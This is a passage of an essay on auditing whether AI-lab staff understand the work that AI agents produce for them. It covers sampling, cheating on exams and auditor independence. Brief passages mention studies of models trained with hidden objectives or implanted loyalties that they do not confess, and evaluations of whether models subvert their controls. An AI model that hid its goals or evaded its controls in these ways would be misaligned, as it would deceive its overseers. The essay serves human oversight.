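Auditors can recover the overall rate if they select at random within each group and know how large the groups are. Here the flagged contributions make up 20% of the total and have a rate of 30%, while the other 80% have a rate of 5%, so the overall rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. This doesn't work for contributions an auditor picked on a hunch, because nobody knows which larger group they represent.

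### From selection to report

Auditors choose which contributions to review in depth from a list. Under the proposal, they compile it by following code changes, experiments, planned releases and the allocation of computing power. Work missing from the list cannot be selected, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that secret projects could escape review. They expect this to matter less at the leading laboratories, where anyone running a large experiment must request computing power that the company tracks.

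The auditors have a budget of audits for each period, and the time any one unit has to spend on them is limited. The auditors decide what to examine, and after studying a contribution they decide whether to hold a meeting.

If the auditors decide not to go further, they write a screening report, which closes the case. Suppose they chose a new chart of training costs because its pull requests had almost no review comments. In the transcripts they find that the engineer questioned the agent's method, rejected two versions and explained why. The chart also has no effect on any model. The auditors would summarize this evidence, explain why they stopped and move on to something riskier. A screening report contains no grade and can't require the team to do anything, because a team can fail only in a meeting.

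The auditors meet the team behind every contribution chosen at random, because they can't reliably estimate the failure rate if they skip some. Suppose they drew 40 contributions, closed 18 without a meeting because those looked well understood, and found four failures among the other 22. Dividing four by 22 gives 18%, which is probably too high because the auditors had removed the best-looking cases. Dividing four by 40 gives 10%, which is too low if any of the 18 would have failed.

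Missed meetings create a similar gap. If two of 22 random audits end as "Unable to Assess" because the meeting never took place, and two of the other 20 are failures, the failure rate in the sample is between 9% and 18%, depending on whether the missing two would have failed. The auditors should publish both figures, since a team that doesn't understand its work has a reason to put off the meeting.

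After a meeting, the auditors write a report that makes a claim about the team's understanding in each area and cites evidence from the meeting and the records. It also lists gaps, required corrections and optional advice. The laboratory's leaders receive the report, and outside auditors or regulators may receive it too. The laboratory may also publish a redacted version.

The auditors also compile periodic reports of the number of audits, failures and minor gaps, how long problems took to correct, and the share of cases they closed by screening. An audit review board watches that share. A rise may mean that the staff have become better at showing their understanding in the records, or that the auditors have started to avoid difficult meetings.

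### The proposed pilot

Bodkin and colleagues want to try the method at one leading laboratory. They propose at least 22 audits, because 22 would give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of contributions would fail. That chance applies only if the audits are random and independent and the auditors catch every failure.

Two outside auditors would spend about two weeks learning the laboratory's systems and then do two audits a week together, so the pilot would take them about three months of full-time work. Meetings would take 132 hours of staff time (22 meetings of 90 minutes with four people each), and reading the reports would bring the total to about 150 hours, not counting training the auditors and giving them access. The laboratory would respond to the findings, but a failure wouldn't require it to pause anything.

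The researchers would register in advance what they intend to measure, so they couldn't pick favorable results afterwards. They would count the minor gaps and conditional grades in each area, because full failures may be too rare to analyze. At a failure rate of 10%, 22 audits would produce only about two failures. If half the audits revealed a minor gap, the researchers would have 11 cases and could begin to check whether process metrics predict minor gaps.

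They also set targets for whether the method is practical. Preparation should fit the time allowed in 90% of audits, and at least 90% of meetings should take place by the deadline, so no more than two of 22 could miss it. Another target is for how often the two auditors agree. Participants would fill in a survey about how much time the audit took and whether it changed how they work.

### Testing the auditors on people who don't understand

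If the pilot found no gaps in the staff's understanding, the staff might understand their work well, or the auditors might be unable to detect the gaps. Bodkin and colleagues admit that the pilot can't distinguish between these explanations. It could still show what the audits cost and whether auditors agree, but agreement wouldn't show that the auditors are right, because auditors who are easily fooled may agree too.

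A laboratory could tell the explanations apart by including teams that it knows don't understand their work. It could have 40 small teams of volunteers direct agents on new contributions. The teams would have to do this themselves because the auditors compare the people at a meeting with the contribution's history. Half the teams, chosen at random, would study the result for several days, and the other half would approve it after reading only the agent's summary. All of them would then take a fault-finding test. If the summary readers did no better than outsiders, the laboratory could be fairly sure they didn't know the code. The auditors would question all 40 teams without knowing which had studied the result.

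The share of summary-reading teams that failed would show how often the auditors catch real failures, and the share of the other teams that failed would show how often the auditors fail people unfairly. If 12 of the 20 summary-reading teams failed, the auditors' catch rate would be about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%.

How much a pilot shows when all 22 audits were passes depends on the auditors' catch rate. If auditors catch 90% of real failures, no more than about 14% of the laboratory's contributions are likely to be poorly understood. If they catch only 20%, the figure could be as high as 64%, and the 22 passes would be very weak evidence that the contributions are well understood.

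Unlike real contributors, the volunteers would know that they had skipped the reading. The team lead in the fictional audit of the fine-tuning program believed his wrong answer, and people like him may be harder to catch than volunteers who hesitate. The laboratory could make the test more realistic by paying volunteers a bonus for passing and by including some teams that had studied half the code. At 45 hours an audit, 40 more audits would nearly triple the auditors' work, though small contributions should take less time to prepare.

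Researchers already test audits of AI models in this way. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have since released 56 models with implanted behaviors, such as hidden loyalties, that the models don't confess to when asked. The researchers know what an auditor has missed because they planted the behaviors, but comprehension audits have no equivalent yet.

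### Whether a pilot has begun

As of late November 2026, no laboratory appears to have begun piloting comprehension audits. The closest programs bring outside evaluators into the companies to examine models and safeguards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test for behavior such as deception. METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, also have agreements with OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can talk to the engineers responsible for the work, but none of the four projects is described as a test of what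 those engineers understand.

OpenAI's terms would also make a random sample difficult. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases the company can choose which staff the evaluators speak to. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to others, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But if the company can refuse those requests, it could keep evaluators away from the teams most likely to fail, and the calculations above would no longer apply.

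Reporting would also be a problem. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a condition that bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Such a condition would limit what a comprehension audit could report, because its main evidence is what employees say.

Anthropic may be a more likely place to start. In early October it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that such evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's and be able to speak with staff. With that access, two qualified auditors could draw a random sample of contributions and question the people responsible for them.

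## Whether people can pass without understanding

Engineers who know that an auditor may question them can prepare. Some preparation is useful, since an engineer who studies her document filter before the meeting will know it better. But she could also memorize answers without learning the system, or get help during the meeting. Bodkin and colleagues call the result "unrepresentative passing". It matters beyond the team being audited because auditors use a small sample to judge hundreds of contributions that nobody has prepared to discuss.

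### Cramming

An engineer who approved the filter without reading it could read it once she hears about the audit. Bodkin and colleagues rely mainly on short notice to prevent this, but they don't say how much notice engineers should get.

Whether short notice works depends on the size of the contribution. With an agent to explain the code, an engineer could probably learn a small filter in an evening. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people needed about four minutes to find two-thirds of the planted faults in tiny programs they had never seen. A training recipe built from hundreds of pull requests would take much longer to learn. A laboratory could find the right notice period by giving capable outsiders the code, an AI tutor and two days to study, then holding the meeting with them. If most passed, two days would be too long for a contribution of that size.

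Auditors can also compare answers with records from the time of the work. Suppose the engineer explains the filter's 15% limit on digits and symbols perfectly, but the transcripts show that she accepted the agent's first version within a minute. She probably learned about the limit later, although she may have read the code on her own screen without leaving a trace. The auditor could therefore ask what surprised her in the first version, or what she told the agent to change. Inventing these answers is harder than learning the code overnight, because they have to match the transcripts.

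### Coaching and memorized answers

People who have been audited can tell colleagues what to expect, and a laboratory can hold rehearsals. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, trained its staff for inspections by the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), the training materials stressed giving inspectors the "best first answer". The firm's national office believed that good replies significantly affected whether inspectors found deficiencies.

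Follow-up questions are a good defence against coaching if auditors also use them after good answers. An auditor who probes only when an answer sounds weak will miss people who have practised their first answers. Auditors could choose a few topics before the meeting and ask several questions about each, however good the first answer is. Bodkin and colleagues would also rotate auditors to make it harder for a team to learn one person's habits.

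Coaching can take much less work with an agent, which could read the grading rubric and the code, then write likely questions and model answers for the engineer to memorize. But suppose the meeting covers ten topics, each first answer could lead to four follow-ups, and each of those to four more. The engineer would have to memorize 210 answers, and might find it easier to learn the filter. Follow-ups therefore protect well against memorized answers, provided the auditors ask at least two in a row on each topic.

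Bodkin and colleagues also tell auditors not to count rehearsed answers as understanding. This rule is risky, because an engineer who understands a design may sound rehearsed after explaining it at three meetings. An auditor who suspects memorization should change the case, for example by asking what the filter would do with a page that is half tutorial and half song lyrics. If the engineer can work that out, it doesn't matter how polished her earlier answers were.

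### Getting help in the meeting

An engineer could also have AI feed her answers during the meeting, through an earpiece or a window on her screen. The proposal bans this, and auditors who see evidence of it may treat her answers as showing no understanding. But a ban needs supervision, because people in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies used AI anyway.

Meeting in person and sharing the whole screen would stop most hidden help. The AI assistants that the proposal allows for finding and displaying work are a harder problem. If the engineer types "show me where the filter discards tutorials", the assistant has to work out which rule discards them, so the auditor can't tell whether the engineer knows. A plain text search would be safer, because the engineer would have to know what to search for.

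The laboratory could instead send the one person who knows the system. The auditors' control over who attends works well against a borrowed expert, but less well if the laboratory makes one strong engineer a nominal reviewer of every contribution. Each question needs only one contributor who can answer it, so every team could pass on her answers alone. If she covered 30 contributions in a quarter, she would have about 17 hours for each, while auditors would spend 45. That may be enough to understand a chart of training costs but not a training recipe. Auditors should record who answers the questions and notice when the same person keeps appearing.

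### Learning before the audit and after it

The proposal seems to treat newly gained knowledge inconsistently. If an engineer learns how the filter works the night before the audit, the auditors discount what she learned, and she can fail. If she instead learns it after failing, the auditors verify her knowledge and lift the restrictions, even though she might know exactly the same things in both cases.

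Auditors discount late study so that the audit measures whether people understood the work when they approved it. Their understanding at that point indicates how the laboratory handles contributions that no one audits. Auditors still accept late study as remediation, because somebody should understand the filter before the laboratory relies on it, even if no one did at approval.

Using a single grade for whether the team understood the contribution at approval and whether it understands it now tempts engineers to hide last-minute study. An engineer who admits, as the rules require, that she studied the night before the audit may stop her team's release, when she might have passed by keeping quiet. Auditors could remove much of this temptation by reporting the two results separately. A gap at approval would count towards the unit's record, but only a gap that still existed would stop the release.

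Remediation also gives the team a second chance to cram. The follow-up meeting covers only the required improvements, so the team knows what the auditors will ask about. The fictional fine-tuning team could study how its program scores unfinished experiments and learn nothing else. The follow-up should include a task the team hasn't seen, such as finding a fault planted in a neighboring part of the code. Perhaps the auditors should also do another short check two months later.

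### A blameless meeting that can stop a release

Bodkin and colleagues want the meeting to resemble a blameless postmortem, a discussion in which people at a software company reconstruct what went wrong after a failure without looking for someone to punish. People speak more freely in a postmortem because the damage has already happened and admitting a mistake has few consequences for them. In a comprehension audit, saying "I don't know" can stop the team's release, which the team, at least, would see as damage.

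The ban on blame encourages people to admit gaps that the auditors might miss, and the pause stops the laboratory from releasing something its staff don't understand. But the pause also gives people a reason to hide those gaps.

The conflict is smaller when an audit happens soon after the contribution is finished, since fewer people are waiting for it then. The auditors could also give a conditional pass to a team that admits a gap before anyone asks, as long as the gap poses no immediate danger. The proposed pilot can't show how serious the conflict is, because failing it wouldn't stop anything, so people may be more candid than they would be later.

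### Examining reactor operators and pilots

Other professions have dealt with these problems by combining several kinds of examination. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets its standards for examining reactor operators in NUREG-1021, *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (current edition: Scheetz, Buchanan and colleagues, 2021).

Applicants take a written paper and an operating test. In the walk-through part of the operating test, an examiner gives the applicant individual tasks, such as starting a pump, and asks about them. In the simulator part, a crew deals with a series of faults in a copy of the control room. Once licensed, operators must still pass an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination about every two years.

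According to the NRC's 2021 notice of the new edition, a plant may write, supervise and grade the written exam itself. For the operating test, the only role the notice lists for the plant is preparing it. The NRC also checks the quality of the test. In a worked example in Scheetz and colleagues' standards, reviewers find 4 of 15 tasks and 3 of 33 simulator events unsatisfactory, which is 14.6% of the test. Two comprehension auditors could review each other's agendas in a similar way.

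A single pass mark can hide an important gap. *CPNPP Comments on Draft Revision 12 of NUREG-1021*, from the Comanche Peak nuclear plant, quotes a sentence from the previous edition about operators seeking a senior license. It said they could still pass overall if they scored below 80% on the basic part of the written exam, though they might need remedial training. The NRC deleted that sentence from the draft of the current edition. Bodkin and colleagues avoid this problem by failing a team for one critical gap, however well it does elsewhere.

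Pilots in the United States also take a written test first, then a practical test with an examiner. The practical test starts with oral questions, such as whether the applicant would make a planned flight in today's weather and what would make them turn back. Then the applicant flies, and the examiner may simulate an engine failure. A pilot who fails has to train again and get an instructor's approval before a retest. If the retest is within 60 days, the examiner can give credit for the parts already passed. The retest can be as narrow as the follow-up in a comprehension audit, but it is harder to pass by memorizing because the pilot still has to fly the maneuver.

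It is hard to find published evidence that marks in either examination predict how well people later do the job. Such evidence would also be hard to collect. Applicants who fail don't get to run a reactor, so nobody can see how they would have done, and serious accidents are too rare to separate good operators from average ones. The main argument for the practical parts is that they resemble the work. The pilot of comprehension audits could produce better evidence, since teams that failed would keep working. Researchers could compare the gaps in each team's understanding with how quickly it repaired later faults.

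### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

High stakes can lead people to cheat on a test even when they know enough to pass it. In 2014, the US Air Force investigated cheating among nuclear missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Officers took three tests a month with about 30 questions each, according to a Defense Department (2014) briefing. The pass mark was 90%, but they felt pressure to score 100%, and in some cases their scores alone decided who got promoted.

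Four officers were at the center of a ring that shared test material by phone. Investigators found the cheating only because they were searching phones in a drug case, and they traced possible cheating back to November 2011. They substantiated 79 of the 88 cases they reviewed, which included officers who knew about the cheating and didn't report it. The Air Force removed nine leaders, and the base's wing commander resigned. According to an investigation report quoted by the Observer-Reporter, leaders had pressed young officers for high scores "while tacitly condoning" help for those who might fall short.

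Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who ordered the investigation, said that none of the officers had needed the answers to pass. A retest of the whole missile force gives his claim some support. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reports that 95.6% of 472 officers passed, in line with earlier results. But that figure doesn't separate the officers who had cheated from the rest, and everyone had reason to study hard for the retest.

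The Air Force case shows why audits should not demand perfection. Wilson said that fear of failure had kept officers from identifying and working on their weaknesses. The Air Force began recording only whether officers passed or failed, and planned to put more weight on simulator exercises and on watching crews at work. Comprehension audits could go wrong in the same way. Bodkin and colleagues want periodic reports to list the rate of minor gaps and break down results by unit. If executives used those figures to rank their teams, people would have a reason to hide even gaps too minor to make them fail.

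### Unsupervised exams and a stolen list at KPMG

KPMG's staff cheated on internal exams that tested their knowledge of accounting. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) describes how they shared answers by emailing pictures or handing over printed copies. Partners in charge of audits swapped answers with people who worked for them. Some staff also lowered the pass mark by changing a number in a web link, and sometimes passed with fewer than 25% of their answers correct.

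These methods depend on people taking an online exam unsupervised. KPMG staff cheated on some exams that were part of training the SEC had ordered after finding faults in the firm's audits. A laboratory would take the same risk if it let a team that had failed show its new knowledge through an online quiz.

KPMG also obtained secret lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. PCAOB inspectors had found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they examined in 2013, and the firm wanted better results. It hired a PCAOB employee, who brought the 2015 list with him. KPMG had already locked all but two of the files for that year's inspections, and nobody seems to have altered any of them. In 2016, senior staff used a new list to have files reviewed and revised before the inspectors saw them. The SEC found that KPMG's results improved substantially.

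Comprehension auditors should copy and lock the records of a contribution before announcing an audit. They also have to hide which contributions they will audit, which is difficult when they work on the laboratory's computers, because the laboratory may be able to see which files they open and guess which team is next. The auditors could avoid this by copying the whole codebase, or by also opening the files of many teams they don't intend to audit.

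### Reused answers at Ernst and Young

Cheating at Ernst and Young (EY) shows that warnings aren't enough to stop people from passing exams dishonestly. Between 2012 and 2015, more than 200 of the firm's audit staff used a software flaw to pass training exams. The Minnesota Board of Accountancy (2025) found that the flaw let people pass with as few as one correct answer. The firm disciplined staff and repeatedly told them not to cheat.

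Cheating at EY continued by another method. Almost 50 employees shared answer keys to an ethics exam for accountants between 2017 and 2021, and hundreds more cheated on training courses, according to Bloomberg News' *EY Pays $100 Million SEC Fine Over CPA Ethics Exam Cheaters*. In June 2019, the head of the US firm told staff not to cheat. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Imposes Largest-Ever Audit-Firm Penalty in Exam-Cheating Case* reports that at least 91 professionals shared and used answer keys after that warning. EY paid a $100 million penalty, partly because it had misled the SEC about the problem, according to the SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022).

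Engineers who have been audited can share the answers with others, but this helps only if the next audit uses the same questions. Auditors can avoid much of this problem by asking about the specific work being audited, because knowing the questions about one filter won't help a team that built something else. They should still avoid using a standard set of planted faults, since engineers could tell each other what those are.

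Since 2021, the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, has sanctioned nine firms for failing to control the sharing of answers on internal training exams. The auditors who shared answers had a professional duty to be honest, so a laboratory shouldn't assume that its engineers would behave better in an unsupervised test.

### Whether accountability makes people check

The prospect of an audit could instead lead people to understand more of their work. Bodkin and colleagues base this hope on the 1996 experiments by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues.

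In two experiments, one with students and one with airline pilots, participants did simulated flying tasks with automated aids. The researchers looked at whether people checked the aids against other information and counted errors, such as following a wrong instruction from an aid or missing a problem it hadn't reported. People who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer of these errors.

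But the researchers' attempt to hold the pilots accountable had no significant effect. The difference was between pilots who said they felt accountable and those who didn't, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way in the first place. A later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, published in 2000, provides better support for holding people accountable, because making them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced their errors.

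In both the flying tasks and work with AI agents, a person has to notice when an automated system that is usually right makes a mistake. But checking an instrument takes seconds, while reading a large change takes hours. The experiments also measured checking and errors, not whether people understood how the automation worked.

People may also feel less accountable in an audit. If auditors chose 22 of 400 contributions at random, a team that had finished five of them would have about a one-in-four chance of being audited at least once. Even if the team were audited, a member could hope that a colleague knew the answers.

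A laboratory could measure the effect by telling a random half of its teams that auditors might select their work over the next three months. It would plant harmless faults in some of the agents' changes and count how many each group caught before approval. If the teams that expected audits caught more, the audits would be improving people's work as well as measuring what they know. If those teams wrote better notes but caught no more faults, they would only be preparing for the audit.

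## Whether outside auditors can judge reliably and independently

Follow-up questions expose a memorized answer only if the auditor can tell that it is wrong. The auditor must also be willing to fail the team, and somebody has to act on the result. US bank regulators described similar conditions in their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank loses money by relying on a faulty or misused model. They called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them corrected. This depends on those people's competence, incentives and influence. The 2026 revision excludes generative and agentic AI, but the same three conditions are useful for judging auditors of AI laboratories.

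### What auditors have to know

Bodkin and colleagues want auditors with expert technical knowledge, but few such people work as outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that specialist non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Many academics have the technical skills, and Brundage and colleagues suggest training some of them as auditors.

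Even an excellent academic won't know a laboratory's unpublished methods. During the two weeks of onboarding, auditors would learn these from source code and training materials, much as new technical staff do. But they may also learn the laboratory's mistakes about its own systems. If an auditor learns from the training materials that a document filter keeps programming tutorials, when it actually removes them, the auditor may accept the same wrong answer from an engineer.

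Former employees of the laboratory would need less onboarding, but they may own shares in it or have friends there. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit. If a long waiting period between leaving the laboratory and auditing it would exclude too many experts, recent employees could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor.

The proposal rotates auditors to counter coaching. Rotation also makes auditors less likely to become friendly with a team, but each replacement has to learn the systems. If a laboratory replaced both auditors every three months, they would spend about 15% of their time on onboarding. Replacing one at a time would always leave an auditor who knows the systems.

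Some questions require less expertise from the auditor than others. In the fictional audit of the fine-tuning program, the auditor exposed the lead's mistake by asking to see the relevant code, and could have done so without knowing how the program scored unfinished experiments. In a prediction test, the auditor can check the answers against what the system does. Auditors need the most expertise when they ask why a team chose a design or whether its explanation of a result is plausible.

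### When auditors rely on AI

Auditors also have more code than they can read, so the proposal lets them use AI as long as they can run the meeting and justify the grade from their own understanding.

This rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because an auditor who has learned a wrong explanation from an AI may believe they understand the system. Suppose an auditor asks an AI how the document filter works, and the AI repeats the documentation's claim that the filter keeps technical writing. The engineer gives the same answer because she read the same documentation. The auditor marks her answer correct, although nobody has checked the code.

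The auditor should check any answer that could decide a grade by reading the relevant code or running the program on a suitable case. A laboratory could also give its auditors a prediction test before the meeting. An auditor who predicts no better than an outsider isn't ready to grade the team.

### Who checks the auditors

Besides hearing appeals, the audit review board would look for gaps in what auditors cover, signs that they rely too much on AI, and differences in how strictly they grade. It could use the auditors' agendas, reports, and meeting minutes or recordings, which the laboratory would keep in a tamper-proof system.

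Auditors would also meet periodically with representatives of the research staff to clarify the rubrics and make grading more consistent. The staff may know which questions are unreasonable, but they benefit from an easier exam, so the board should approve any change to the pass mark.

The board could be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal team, which would be the least independent of the three. Brundage and colleagues propose an outside body modeled on the PCAOB, the US regulator of financial auditors. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. One way to inspect an audit, they suggest, is to have a second auditor repeat it with equivalent access.

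Repeating a comprehension audit is difficult because the team has already heard the questions. A second auditor could grade a recording of the first audit, but that wouldn't reveal what the first auditor failed to ask. So before watching the recording, the second auditor could use the same records to list the topics the audit should cover. If that list included an important topic that the first auditor never raised, the board would have reason to doubt the original pass.

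An oversight body can also be compromised, as the PCAOB was when one of its employees took a secret inspection list to KPMG, a firm it inspects. So the board overseeing these auditors also needs evidence that doesn't depend on anybody's opinion, such as how often auditors give a failing grade to volunteers who approved work without reading it.

### How often two auditors agree

A team's grade is partly luck if it depends on which auditor the team gets. In the proposed pilot, two auditors would grade each team separately before discussing it. Bodkin and colleagues want them to agree on at least 90% of the ratings for the five topical areas, and at least 90% of the time on whether an area contains a minor gap.

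A 90% agreement target is too easy to meet when nearly everyone passes. Suppose two auditors ignore the answers and each passes 95% of cases at random. They will both pass a case 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, and both fail it 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. They will agree on 90.5% of cases by chance, which is enough to meet the target.

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for chance agreement:

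κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the auditors agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each passes people. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less. If the random auditors agreed on 90% of cases, their kappa would be (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

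The pilot's 22 audits would each cover five areas, producing 110 ratings. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table below treats every rating as either a clear pass or a gap. It shows two invented pairs of auditors, each with 90% agreement.

| | Both pass the area | Both find a gap | Only one finds a gap | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 99 | 0 | 11 | 90% | −0.05 |
| Second pair | 77 | 22 | 11 | 90% | 0.73 |

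The first pair of auditors don't agree on any gaps. If one of them blocked a team's release, the other would have allowed it. The second pair agree on most of the gaps, so their grades are much more credible.

Kappa is unreliable when gaps are rare, though. Suppose one auditor finds five gaps and the other finds six. If they have four gaps in common, kappa is 0.71, but if they have only three in common, it falls to 0.52. The researchers should therefore publish the counts as well as kappa, and report what share of the gaps found by either auditor both of them found. In this example, that share would fall from four of seven to three of eight. The ratings of minor gaps may be more informative, since those gaps should be more common.

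Even a high kappa would show only that two auditors who heard the same answers graded them alike. Results of oral examinations can also vary because different examiners ask different questions. A laboratory could measure this by having two pairs of auditors prepare separately and question the same team on the same day. The team would learn something from the first meeting, so the laboratory should vary which pair goes first. Using two pairs would nearly double the auditors' work, but doing so for a few contributions would show whether the choice of questions often changes the result.

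### Who pays, who chooses and who can end the arrangement

A competent auditor may still hesitate to fail a team if the laboratory can take its business elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate may approve almost anything. They say this happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Making the fee independent of the result doesn't solve the problem, because the auditor may want to be hired again.

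The small number of leading laboratories makes this worse. In other fields, rules treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. A firm would need at least seven clients to keep each one below 15%. It could add clients outside frontier AI, but it might then have fewer staff who know the laboratories well.

Insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the whole industry could pay auditors instead. An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to want accurate audits, but a weaker one for disasters that cost far more than its policies cover. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one of these arrangements, because there is little evidence about which works best.

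An evaluator funded by charity can still be under pressure from a laboratory if it depends on that laboratory for access to the next model. Bodkin and colleagues see mandatory outside audits as a strong protection when the laboratory can't choose its auditor. Laboratories currently do choose their auditors, and Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that this worries some experts.

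Anthropic expects evaluators to have expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). These conditions cover much of what effective challenge requires, but none of them gives an evaluator the power to stop a release. Engineering and research leaders would have to enforce even the pause that follows a failed comprehension audit, and the auditors would check whether they did.

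### What access auditors have

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can give. All four include some contact with staff, but the lower levels are mainly about how the company makes decisions. The table compares the four levels with two arrangements that laboratories have announced.

| Arrangement | Contact with staff | Could auditors test understanding? |
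|---|---|---|
| Level 1, usually a few weeks | Interviews with key staff about governance and reporting lines | No, they would mostly ask about procedures |
| Level 2, at least several months | Interviews across safety, security, policy and product about how decisions are made in practice | Only with broader access |
| Level 3, several years | Interviews with all relevant staff about any system or decision | Yes |
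| Level 4, continuous | The same, with interviews at short notice | Yes, and staff would have little time to prepare |
| METR at Anthropic | Conversations similar to those between colleagues | Perhaps, but not about model architecture |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | In many cases, conversations with staff the company chooses | Not with a random sample, unless OpenAI allows it |

Bodkin and colleagues say that Level 2 would give comprehension auditors the access they need. That seems optimistic, because the typical access that Brundage and colleagues list for this level doesn't include source code or interviews with the researchers and engineers who build the models. Level 3 would suit comprehension auditors better because they could examine any system and interview all relevant staff, and somebody other than the laboratory would pay them. But in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought Level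 3 might not be feasible until early 2027, even with significant investment.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on October 15, 2026, may already come closer. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is encouraging its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

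With this access, an auditor could probably question the engineer responsible for a document filter. But if an engineer had changed the model's architecture, the auditor wouldn't be allowed to learn whether the engineer's answers about it were right. Employees would also be encouraged to talk but not required to attend an examination. The day before the announcement, METR asked developers to allow private staff interviews, Reuters reports. These might help people admit that they approved work they hadn't read, but a comprehension audit would also need to question the team together.

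METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified. These terms are better than those of METR's earlier assessment, from which Anthropic removed much of the key evidence. Evaluators at Anthropic's lowest level of access still need the company's permission to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the part of Anthropic's risk report on chemical and biological weapons.

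Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Six people can't read everything, but they could examine a useful sample. At the pace proposed for the pilot, three pairs of auditors could complete 66 comprehension audits in a quarter after two weeks of onboarding. If 5% of contributions would fail, accurate audits of 45 chosen at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. But METR's six staff also have to assess models, incidents and safety practices.

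According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's September commitment to outside evaluators includes testing what staff understand. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes evaluators examining models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for developers to engage an independent evaluator to review their evaluations and risk reports. An evaluator could do either job well without learning whether anyone understood the code.

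Laws could make access more secure, because a laboratory can't easily cancel an audit that the law requires. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed in 2026, is due to require audits from 2028. But if such a law only requires auditors to check whether a company follows its safety procedures, they can rely on records and interviews about those procedures. To test understanding, they would also need the power to choose contributions, see the code and summon the people responsible.

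### Whether testing people costs too much

Testing whether people can oversee AI may be too expensive to do routinely. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses this problem for the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training. Or the auditor could have the overseer monitor the system for a set time, and record whether the overseer notices its errors and overrides them correctly.

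The checklist is cheap but may not show whether oversight works. The test gives better evidence but requires people who know how to design and interpret experiments. Its results may not apply to other systems, and it's unclear whether companies should repeat it after every software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues worry about the burden on companies and suggest combining the two methods, for example by testing people when the checklist result is unclear.

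Cost is a serious objection to testing overseers at thousands of small companies, but a weaker one for a few leading AI laboratories. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that a Level 2 audit might cost $1 million or more, which those laboratories can afford. It also matters less that the results have limited relevance elsewhere, because a comprehension audit is meant to establish only whether particular people understand a particular contribution.

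Deciding how often to repeat the tests is harder. An agent might rewrite the document filter a month after its engineer passes, and her result would then be weak evidence that she understands the new version. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. If every rewrite required another full audit, the amount of auditing would rise with the agents' output. A laboratory could limit it by auditing a new random sample each quarter and repeating individual audits only for its most important systems.

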